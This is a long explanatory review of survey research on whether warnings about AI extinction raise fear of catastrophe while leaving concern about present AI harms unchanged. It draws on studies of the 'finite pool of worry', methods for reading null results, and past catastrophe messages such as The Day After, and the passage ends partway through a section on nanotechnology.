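# Do apocalyptic warnings about AI raise fear of catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms?

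## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Apocalyptic framing of artificial intelligence (AI) presents it mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A prominent example is the one-sentence statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Critics argue that such warnings draw attention, money and political effort away from harm that AI already causes, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi tested this hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

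The question has two parts: whether an apocalyptic warning raises people's concern about catastrophe, and whether it leaves their concern about present harms unchanged. The second answer means little unless the first is yes. If the warning doesn't make readers more worried about catastrophe, their steady worry about biased algorithms can't show whether one fear displaces another.

### Two classes of risk, and some awkward cases

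The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk* defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it. Most people in the AI debate have extinction in mind, though, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose keeping the term mainly for extinction. They also show that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. This is a problem for survey designers, since a question about "catastrophe" may make one respondent think of human extinction and another of a disaster that humanity would survive.

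Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause. Hoes and Gilardi's examples include biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography (fabricated sexual images of real people) and job loss.

Job loss shows that the division between present harms and catastrophe is only rough. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator suffers an immediate harm. An economy in which machines do nearly all paid work has not arrived, and on a gloomy view it could permanently leave most people with no control over their future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records one speaker who thinks that everyday reliance on AI will irreversibly erode human competence and calls this an existential danger. Existing kinds of AI could also contribute to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues list AI-assisted bioweapons among the routes to extinction,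 and the AI involved could be a language model rather than a superintelligence.

Survey respondents still seem to distinguish existential risks from immediate ones. In the Zurich data, answers about existential risks clustered together, separately from answers about immediate risks. But researchers have to assign each item to one class or the other, and their choice could affect the result. If they count mass unemployment as a catastrophe, for example, they could find distraction, or miss it, for that reason alone.

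### What "concern" can mean

People's judgments of what AI can do, how likely it is to cause a harm and how severe that harm would be can change independently. Someone may readily agree that AI could flood an election with fake videos, but be far less sure whether it will do so in the next ten years or how much damage would follow. Hoes and Gilardi began with a single measure of capability, realised that it might be mixing up likelihood and impact, and asked about all three in their last experiment.

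Worry usually means a feeling, and none of those three is worry in that sense. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (Meier and Song, 2025) uses a scale that measures feeling and severity separately and splits likelihood into the chance that the hazard occurs and the chance that it harms you if it does. A warning might well raise someone's estimate of the odds of disaster without changing how she feels about it.

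Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think important. Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, asked Americans to rate the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and also to rank it against five other issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. They used both measures because a person can give an issue a high score and still put it near the bottom of the list. Rankings are also a problem for testing the distraction hypothesis. If a warning moves extinction by AI up the list, another issue must move down, even if the respondent worries about that issue as much as before. Ratings avoid this problem because a respondent can raise the score of one issue without lowering another.

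The last thing to measure is what people would do, such as sign a petition, back a law or accept public spending. In *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of attitudes to the coronavirus and climate change, people who perceived more threat also gave more support to government spending on research to reduce it. This correlation does not show that making people feel more threatened would increase their support.

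### One person's worries, the public agenda, and money and law

Critics who say that extinction talk "distracts" usually mean that it affects the public agenda (what newspapers, parties and officials spend their time on) or money and law. They rarely mean that it changes how a single reader feels about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from press articles and found four alleged effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. A survey experiment measures how people respond to a text they have read, so it does not measure any of these effects directly.

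Extinction warnings could push bias out of the news without lowering anybody's concern about bias. A reader can worry about both, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating language models as human-like, makes the same distinction. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction within individuals but leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

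The higher levels need not be zero-sum either, even though hours and budgets are limited. Swoboda and colleagues note that new investment can pay for work on both kinds of risk, and that rules for present harms may also lower future risks. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing against the dangers that some models of existential risk describe. Settling whether these levels are zero-sum takes other kinds of evidence, such as counts of news coverage, polls on the most important problem, budgets and statutes.

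### Four things a warning could do to concern about present harms

The distraction hypothesis, at least in its psychological form, requires worry about catastrophe to crowd out worry about present harms. It rests on the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes as the idea that people have limited emotional resources, so worry about one threat may diminish worry about another. If this is right, a warning should raise concern about catastrophe and lower concern about immediate harms, with the largest drop among the people it frightened most.

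A contrast effect would also lower the ratings, because a biased hiring tool looks minor next to the end of humanity. This requires no new fear, so someone who thinks extinction by AI is nonsense could still give the hiring tool a 6 instead of a 7 after reading about extinction. The shift should appear mostly in judgments of how bad a harm is, less in judgments of how likely it is, and should fade once people stop thinking about the comparison. If participants answer questions right after reading the text, it will be hard to distinguish a contrast effect from crowding out.

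Spillover is the opposite effect, in which greater concern about catastrophe also raises concern about present harms. A forum post on the AI debate states the idea in its title, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that this happens because a very large risk prompts people to think about the many paths that could lead to it, some of which involve existing problems. A warning might also make people more negative about AI in general.

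The order of survey questions can make warnings appear to raise or lower worry about present harms when they don't. An earlier answer can pull later answers towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or push them away, which they call contrast. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song found assimilation. People's ratings of a hazard's severity, and of their feelings about it, shifted towards the likelihood ratings they had just given. The experiment covered only questions about one hazard at a time. If the same happens between hazards, a respondent who has just given extinction a high score may also score misinformation higher, which would look like spillover. Asking the questions in random order helps reduce this problem.

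The remaining possibility is that warnings raise concern about catastrophe and leave concern about present harms unchanged. This is hard to establish because the average can stay the same even when individuals' views change in opposite directions. Singh and Swanson found no overall effect when they framed climate change as a matter of security, human rights or environmental science. Yet some of the framings led Republicans and people on the right to rate climate policy as less important, while Democrats and people on the left sometimes rated it as more important.

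### How to read an experiment

A survey experiment assigns respondents at random to different texts and then asks everyone the same questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, researchers can attribute later differences to the text, as *Surveys in clinical research* explains. Singh and Swanson gave most of their 1,053 respondents a paragraph about climate change, while a control group of 157 read nothing. They measured each paragraph's effect as the difference between its readers' average answer and the control group's.

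The effect an experiment measures depends on its control group. If the control group reads nothing, the experiment measures the effect of adding a warning. But an editor who runs a story on extinction may be dropping one on biased algorithms, and measuring the effect of that swap requires a control group that reads about biased algorithms. People who read the warning could worry about present harms as much as people who read nothing, but a fair amount less than people who read about biased algorithms.

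Here is an invented example. Two hundred people rate their concern about AI-generated misinformation from 1 to 10. Half of them first read an extinction warning, and the control group reads nothing. The control group's mean is 7.2 and the warning group's is 7.1, a fall of 0.1. Papers usually report this as a regression coefficient, which in the simplest case is the same number. The researcher fits the equation

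rating = a + b × W

where W is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for everyone else. The value of a comes out at 7.2, the control mean, and the coefficient b (often printed as β) at −0.1. Coefficients carry the units of their scale: 0.3 is 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, but only about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10.

The average answers of two groups of 100 people would differ a little by chance, even if nobody had read anything. Suppose the answers in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of difference that chance tends to produce, is then 2 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.28. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.65 to +0.45. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016)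 describe this interval as the range of effect sizes most compatible with the data, provided that the assumptions of the analysis hold. Across many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

The P value in this example is 0.72, which means that if the warning had no effect and every other assumption held, a gap of at least 0.1 in either direction would turn up 72% of the time. It does not mean there is a 72% chance that the warning is harmless. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when P is 0.05 or less.

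### "No significant fall" and "no fall that matters"

This invented study found no significant fall in concern, but that does not show that extinction warnings do not distract, because the confidence interval still includes a fall of 0.65 points. Suppose that half a point is the smallest fall that would matter. With a hundred people per group, a study like this would miss a true fall of that size about 58% of the time.

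Now keep the two means and the spread, and change only the number of people:

| People in each group | Change in mean | 95% confidence interval | P value | Is a fall larger than 0.5 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.1 | −0.65 to +0.45 | 0.72 | No |
| 1,600 | −0.1 | −0.24 to +0.04 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.1 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 0.0004 | Yes |

The P value is nearly useless here for judging whether worry about present harms falls by enough to matter. It is highest in the smallest of the three studies, the only one that cannot rule out a serious fall. The largest study finds a statistically significant fall, but it also gives the best evidence that the fall is trivial.

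Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the formal version, equivalence testing. The researcher names the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the chosen bounds. The 90% interval is slightly narrower than the 95% one but gives the same verdicts in the table. No general rule sets the bounds, so Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify them. For the distraction hypothesis, someone has to say how much less worry about bias or misinformation would count as a real loss.

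Psychologists often skip this step. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a nonsignificant finding wrongly treated it as showing no effect.

The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is to find a significant result by chance. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will look significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could have expected three or four significant results even if no real effects existed. Researchers therefore report adjusted P values. *A Novel Approach to the Design and Sample Size Planning* describes the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so 0.01 among twenty tests becomes 0.20. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict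 and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

Adjusting P values upward reduces the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, which is the more worrying error in most research. Here, however, the critics predict an effect, a fall in concern about present harms, and the adjustment makes such a fall easier to dismiss. An adjusted P value above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that the critics are wrong, and the confidence interval is more informative.

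## Does one worry displace another? Research from 1983 to 2025

The distraction hypothesis assumes a "finite pool of worry", in which a new fear reduces existing ones. A rival idea, which psychologists call affect generalisation, is that fear spreads, so an extinction warning should leave readers more worried about biased algorithms and most other things. Researchers have tested these ideas on drought, war, disease and climate change, and have found quite different results for worry than for attention.

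### A sad story raises estimates of many dangers

The classic evidence that fear of one risk spreads to others is Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky's *Affect, generalization, and the perception of risk* (1983). Some participants read a short account, written like a newspaper report, of one person's death from leukaemia, fire or homicide. All participants then estimated how many people die each year from a range of causes. Those who had read about a death gave higher estimates for many different causes, even though a single death is almost no evidence about national death rates.

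The rise was no larger for dangers that resembled the one in the story, although Johnson and Tversky had expected it to be. A story about a happy event lowered estimates across the board. Mood is the likelier cause, because if readers had been drawing conclusions from the facts of the story, similarity should have mattered. A death from leukaemia might reasonably make a reader think again about other cancers, but hardly about floods.

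By this logic, an extinction warning should raise worry about both deepfakes and plane crashes. But Johnson and Tversky measured people's risk estimates straight after they read an upsetting story, and moods pass. A reader who raises every estimate may also rank the dangers in the same order as before, and so not change their mind about which one the government should deal with first. And an abstract statement about humanity may not upset people as much as a story about one person's death.

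### From coping with bad news to a pool of worry

The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the phrase "finite pool of worry". Their 1991 paper, *Preferences for separating or combining events*, mainly examined whether people would rather have two emotional events on the same day or on different days. People tended to want bad events kept apart, and Linville and Fischer suggested that coping with a loss uses up resources that take time to recover. This theory of coping does not show that fear of one threat reduces fear of another.

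In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist at Columbia University, applied the idea to climate change. She wanted to explain why global warming frightened the public so little. She warned that making it more vivid to raise concern might lower concern about other risks, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She advised scientists and policymakers to consider together all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

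Her main evidence was a 2004 experiment that she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, and in each they rated four worries from 0 to 10: politics (including taxes), the weather and climate, the price of supplies, and the price of crops at harvest. The second scenario added a seasonal forecast of unfavourable La Niña conditions. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about climate and less about politics, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed.

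This is the right kind of test, because the same people rated several worries before and after bad news about one of them, but the evidence is rather thin. Weber's paper doesn't report the number of farmers, the size of the drop, or what happened to the two worries about prices. It also describes no comparison group that went through both scenarios without the forecast, so some of the drop could have come from answering the same questions twice. A contrast effect would also produce the result, because taxes may look less serious next to a failed harvest.

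Weber also reports that farmers who worried more about politics worried less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two scenarios. She interprets this as a sign that worry is limited. But differences between farms could also produce a negative correlation, even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited. A farmer with good irrigation, for example, may have less to fear from drought but just as much to fear from taxes.

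Her other example, for which she gives no figures, is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when fear of terrorism seemed to reduce concern about the environment and civil liberties. Later researchers studied the recession that began in 2008 and the Japanese earthquake of 2011. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review this work in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* and find some support for displacement. In Britain and the United States, for instance, the recession seemed to lower concern about climate change.

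A recession frightens people, but it also changes what they can afford. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes "rational prioritization", in which people under acute pressure deliberately give a slow hazard lower priority for a while. A man who has lost his job may decide that carbon taxes can wait. He may still worry about climate change, and he may go back to his old view once he finds work.

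Weber's paper also gives a reason to doubt that a written warning would displace much worry. She argues that personal experience of harm creates worry far more effectively than a description does. The farmers could picture a drought on their own land. Most people know of extinction by AI only from descriptions, and if a description doesn't frighten them, it shouldn't displace their other worries.

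### Zero-sum agenda-setting

The finite pool of worry is easily confused with a claim about public attention that the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu made in 1992. His paper, *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, the process by which news coverage influences which issues the public considers important. Zhu argued that one issue rises on the agenda at the expense of others because newspapers have limited space and audiences have limited time. He used news coverage and opinion polls to test the theory on three issues that competed for Americans' attention in the early 1990s (the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit) and found support for it.

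One issue can displace another in polls without anyone worrying less about the first. A woman who fears for her job may tell a pollster one month that the recession is the country's most important problem, then name the war the next month, when troops are in combat, though she may fear for her job as much as before. Polls that allow only one answer per person also create some of the competition between issues, as any ranking does.

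Critics of extinction warnings are mostly concerned with the public agenda, so evidence against a finite pool of worry would leave much of their complaint unanswered.

### COVID-19 and concern about climate change

The pandemic allowed a much larger test because it gave hundreds of millions of people, most of whom already had an opinion about climate change, a serious new worry within weeks. Attention to the climate fell quickly. Web searches for "climate change" soared in September 2019, after Greta Thunberg spoke at the United Nations, but by the summer of 2020 searches on environmental issues had dropped to new lows, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

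*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether concern fell too. It compared the answers of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 with the same people's answers in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

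Another five questions asked whether climate change was real and caused by humans. These mattered because earlier work on the recession had found that displaced concern showed up as doubt about the science. On four of the five, people had become slightly more convinced. All the changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

This is stronger evidence against a meaningful fall than most null results. The P values for the belief questions imply a margin of error of less than 0.1 points on each change. If the seriousness questions were about as precise, a fall of a quarter of a point would probably have been detected. When the same people compared the two threats directly, 43% called COVID-19 the bigger threat to the future of the UK and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change.

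Evensen and colleagues asked people whether climate change was real and serious, but not how much they worried about it, which is what the finite pool hypothesis makes predictions about. Someone can go on believing that climate change is serious while worrying about it much less. A third of the original sample also dropped out between the two surveys. The fourteen months between them included school strikes, Australian wildfires and a new legal target for British emissions, any of which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. The researchers doubt this, because having heard about such events did not predict a change in how serious people thought the problem was.

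Meanwhile, British Twitter users posted much less about climate change. Among about 124 million tweets with a UK location, the share containing "climate" fell from an average of 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Only 1.5% of the tweets contained "covid", far too few to have caused that fall just by increasing the total. But the survey gave little sign that people had come to think climate change was less serious.

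Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry itself. They asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much attention they paid to several threats and how worried they were about each, and tracked Twitter and the news over the same period. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They found the same pattern in a large American sample followed over time. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. They also wrote that no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis had existed before, which is striking given co-author Weber's 2006 article.

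Sisco, Constantino and colleagues' *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), a conference poster presenting an early version of the results, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, with daily data from six cities. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Higher case numbers also went with more worry about terrorism, which has no obvious connection to a virus. The poster's summary, "worry begets worry", is what Johnson and Tversky would have predicted. One possible explanation is that people saw the pandemic and climate change as similar or related, but this accounted for only part of the link.

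These are correlations over a few very unusual months. A bad week at home could make someone more anxious about everything, without one fear causing another. Still, if worry about COVID-19 had displaced much worry about the climate, the two should have moved in opposite directions.

In the poster's data, attention to the pandemic was also associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but more attention to the economy and unemployment. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about it were often also about the economy and jobs. This matters for AI because competition for attention seems to depend on whether people see two problems as separate.

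### Calmer tweets and a war

Some researchers still defend the finite pool, mostly with data from Twitter. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were high, there were fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The study measured tweets, but Stony Brook Medicine announced it under the headline *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*.

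In *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), Hsieh and colleagues analyzed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. They scored the emotion in each tweet with three standard word lists, and accounted for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions in these tweets fell during surges of COVID-19. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

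This is the best recent evidence for the finite pool, and it picks up feelings that a survey question about seriousness would miss. But the tone of tweets can change because different people are tweeting. Suppose ten frightened people and ten calm people normally post about the climate. If five of the frightened people switch to posting about the virus, the frightened share falls from a half to a third, even though all twenty feel the same as before. Surveys that ask the same people the same questions don't have this problem, so they should probably count for more here.

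Evidence is mixed on war, which produces more severe worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek found the reverse pattern in Ukraine, where they used telephone interviews with 2,014 adults in September and October 2023. They asked people how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half answered 10 to the question about the war. About 56% of them were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or less.

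After adjusting for age, sex and region, the worst-affected group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 3.08). People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ clearly from the least affected. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a shattering experience makes people more alert to other threats.

Another possible explanation is that some people choose the top answer to every question. The interviews also took place only once, during a drought, and there are no comparable data from before the invasion. War damages the environment directly, so respondents may not have separated that damage from climate change. The Ukrainian figures make it hard to believe that extreme worry leaves no room for other worries, but they don't show that the war caused the extra worry.

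### What happens when researchers assign the threat at random

Surveys taken during a crisis cannot separate the effects of a new worry from the crisis's other effects. Randomised experiments can, but few have tested displacement directly. *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* did so almost incidentally, by giving some participants a text about terrorism and then measuring how threatening all participants found COVID-19. Those who had read about terrorism rated the virus very slightly less threatening, by 0.01 on the study's measure (95% interval −0.03 to 0.00).

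Even that small drop may have occurred simply because readers believed the text, which dismissed COVID-19 as a prominent threat. Extinction warnings vary in the same way. Some describe only a catastrophe, while others also dismiss other harms as minor by comparison. If people became less concerned about those harms after reading the second kind, that would be ordinary persuasion, not evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry.

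In the same experiment, reading a text about COVID-19 did not make people feel more threatened by it, probably because they were already too worried for a few paragraphs to worry them more. This text therefore could not be used to test whether one worry displaces another.

Experiments on political support have given mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large European survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. An experiment in Germany by Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action. People can also support a policy less without worrying less about the problem, for instance if they think the money should go to defence this year.

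### Two harms from one technology

All of these studies compare separate problems: drought and taxes, a virus and the climate, a war and the weather. The dispute about AI concerns two kinds of harm from the same technology, so it isn't clear that the findings apply to it.

Worries about AI catastrophe and present AI harms may well compete less for attention than unrelated worries do. Unemployment gained attention alongside the virus because people connected the two, and a reader alarmed about AI in general may take more interest in any story about it. But the two worries could also compete more. An editor who wants only one article on AI this week has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software, while a story about a flood wouldn't compete for that slot.

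One action could also displace others. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger, feel better and stop. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or to have crop insurance. If voters or legislators think of AI as one danger, a law against its most extreme uses might leave them feeling that they have dealt with it, even if the law does nothing about bias or deepfakes.

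Worries about AI are also newer for most people than worries about climate change, and may be easier to shift in either direction. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020, because beliefs settle as people grow familiar with a subject.

An experiment on AI therefore has to measure worry about both kinds of harm after the same warning, as Hoes and Gilardi did. Asking about an unrelated danger, such as plane crashes, would also help. If a warning about AI raised worry about plane crashes as much as worry about deepfakes, the cause would probably be a general change in mood rather than anything readers had concluded about AI.

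## Catastrophe messages about nuclear war, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, 1983 to 2018

Researchers studied catastrophe messages about other technologies decades before the dispute over AI. Their work gives decent evidence on whether such messages frighten people and change their politics. The evidence on whether the messages distract people from present harms is weaker, because in most of the studies researchers asked only about the catastrophe or the technology as a whole, not about the technology's ordinary harms.

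### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and many of the survivors die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Supporters of nuclear deterrence also expected this and were furious. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, kept the next day free to help distraught viewers.

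Americans already had bleak beliefs about nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than fifty studies, reports that people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, on average. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people said they seldom thought or worried about nuclear war, so their worry was too slight to displace much else.

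Dozens of studies measured the film's effects. The clearest result in Fiske's review is a rise in salience, meaning that people thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, not that they ranked it higher as an issue. The effect faded within several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about what would follow an attack, including the food supply, medical care and their own survival. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman were among those who found this, in a 1985 study in the *Journal of Politics*. They also found that some people worried more after watching, especially people with less education.

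The film probably made people more afraid of nuclear war for a while, though less than either side had expected. Not every team found a rise in worry, and Fiske describes the evidence as somewhat uneven. In one study that found emotional effects, they lasted at least a couple of weeks. Overpeck notes that the telephone hotlines set up for distraught viewers received few calls. An older film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had also made its viewers more anxious.

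Policy views hardly changed. Fiske cites fourteen papers that looked for a change in views on nuclear policy, minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found one. Support for arms control and views on defence spending stayed the same. Overpeck mentions a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze movement was the same before and after the film, and a poll reported by *Time* in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching.

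About 77% of Americans already favoured a nuclear freeze by both superpowers, which left limited room for support to rise. The film also said nothing about how to prevent a war. Reagan said that it showed nuclear war would be horrible, and that his policies existed to prevent one. A viewer who had always favoured deterrence could be badly frightened by the film and then want more deterrence.

### Choosing to watch

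Americans chose for themselves whether to watch *The Day After*, and those who watched differed from those who didn't. If viewers were more worried about nuclear war than non-viewers the next day, the film may have raised their worry, or worried people may have been more likely to watch.

Asking the same people before the broadcast helps. If the viewers started at 6 and the non-viewers at 5, both groups rose by one point, and the gap between them was already there. Subtracting one rise from the other gives an effect of zero for watching. But weeks of headlines about the film may have frightened the whole country, and the subtraction would cancel out that real effect of the publicity. The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the film. That is doubtful, since people who planned to watch may also have read more of the coverage. Fiske reports that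 people who had read articles about the film or discussed it with others spent more time thinking about nuclear war.

Another problem is that people who chose to watch may have expected to be upset, because newspapers and psychiatrists had warned for weeks that the film would be traumatic. Fiske cites one experiment in which such expectations probably made the film more upsetting, although other researchers disagreed.

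Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak ran one of the more careful studies and published early findings in *American Psychologist* in 1985. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In their full account, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they report that many of the changes occurred across the entire sample, not only among viewers. They suggest that the controversy around the film contributed to its impact. This is plausible, but other news could also have affected the entire sample. For instance, the American plan to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany had stalled arms talks that autumn.

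Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to affect their answers. People in the "before" survey had already been exposed to the film's publicity, so this design can't measure any effect the publicity had by then.

Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents gave themselves lower chances of surviving a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say that they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Theories of fear appeals, which researchers later applied to climate messages, generally predict that people will plan less action when they have less faith in its effects.

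Fiske's review, by contrast, concludes that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought a nuclear war was. Some of the many studies she summarised were done in classrooms, and a small study can easily miss a modest fall. Schofield and Pavelchak may well have detected a fall that other studies were too small to find. The finding on policy views is more reliable because it recurred in national samples.

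Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to the government. Overpeck reports that the White House received enough calls to keep its operators counting for a day, and that ABC's switchboards received about 1,000, or one for every 100,000 viewers. People also contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

### What the film did to policy

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, states that the film affected both public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. It cites Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that the film made the issue more salient and mobilised people. This account is fair about what people thought about and intended to do, but wrong about their opinions on nuclear policy if Fiske's fourteen papers are right.

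The film did not begin a long rise in fear either. In surveys from the 1980s, Americans' expectations of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out, as Powell points out in a master's thesis on the period.

There is a better case that the film influenced President Reagan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes it as a turning point for foreign policy because of its effect on him, and he wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed". Overpeck is more sceptical because Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe and more than a year passed before the superpowers resumed arms talks. Still, a warning could change policy by changing a president's mind, even if polls show no change in public opinion.

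### The nuclear harms that nobody asked about

After seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, the ABC executive Brandon Stoddard had the idea for *The Day After*. Two weeks after the thriller opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By 1983, Americans had a recent nuclear accident to worry about as well as a possible nuclear war, so researchers could have asked whether seeing a nuclear war on television made people less worried about reactor accidents.

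The film's effects, as Fiske describes them, all concern war and the policies meant to prevent it. The nearest thing to a present harm is defence spending, since the arms race was costing taxpayers money whether or not a war ever came. Opinion on defence spending didn't change, but it is a poor measure of worry about accidents or radioactive waste. These studies therefore can't show whether fear of nuclear war reduces fear of other nuclear harms. They do show that a very frightening message with enormous publicity can make people think about a catastrophe more for a few weeks without changing what they want done about it.

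### Nanotechnology and the same facts read differently

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of billionths of a metre. Its doomsday scenario was "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines escape control and consume the Earth. There were also more ordinary worries, such as whether inhaling tiny particles damages workers' lungs. A researcher could test whether the doomsday scenario distracts people from these worries by telling them about grey goo and then asking how concerned they are about lung damage.

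In an early experiment, the political scientist Michael Cobb varied how questions in a national survey presented nanotechnology (*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, 2005). The framing consistently affected Americans' opinions, but the changes were not especially large. This is a bit surprising, because most people knew little about nanotechnology, and opinions on an unfamiliar subject should be easier to shift. The result is a reason not to expect opinions about AI to shift much just because AI is new.

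Descriptions of specific risks and benefits had more influence than appeals to general beliefs about the merits of science. The 2023 extinction statement falls somewhere between the two, because it names a specific outcome but does not explain how AI would cause it. This suggests that a story explaining how the disaster would happen might frighten people more.

Cobb studied people's emotions and opinions about nanotechnology as a whole. A person can turn against a technology because of one danger without worrying more about its other dangers, and may even worry less about them. A change in overall opinion is therefore weak evidence about whether one danger distracts people from the others.

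Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues asked why people disagree about nanotechnology. Opinion polls had found that people who were familiar with it tended to think it safe, which suggested that learning about it reassures people. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), a Pew Charitable Trusts press release about the research, Kahan argues that this interpretation has cause and effect backwards, because people who already like technology hear about new inventions sooner than everyone else.

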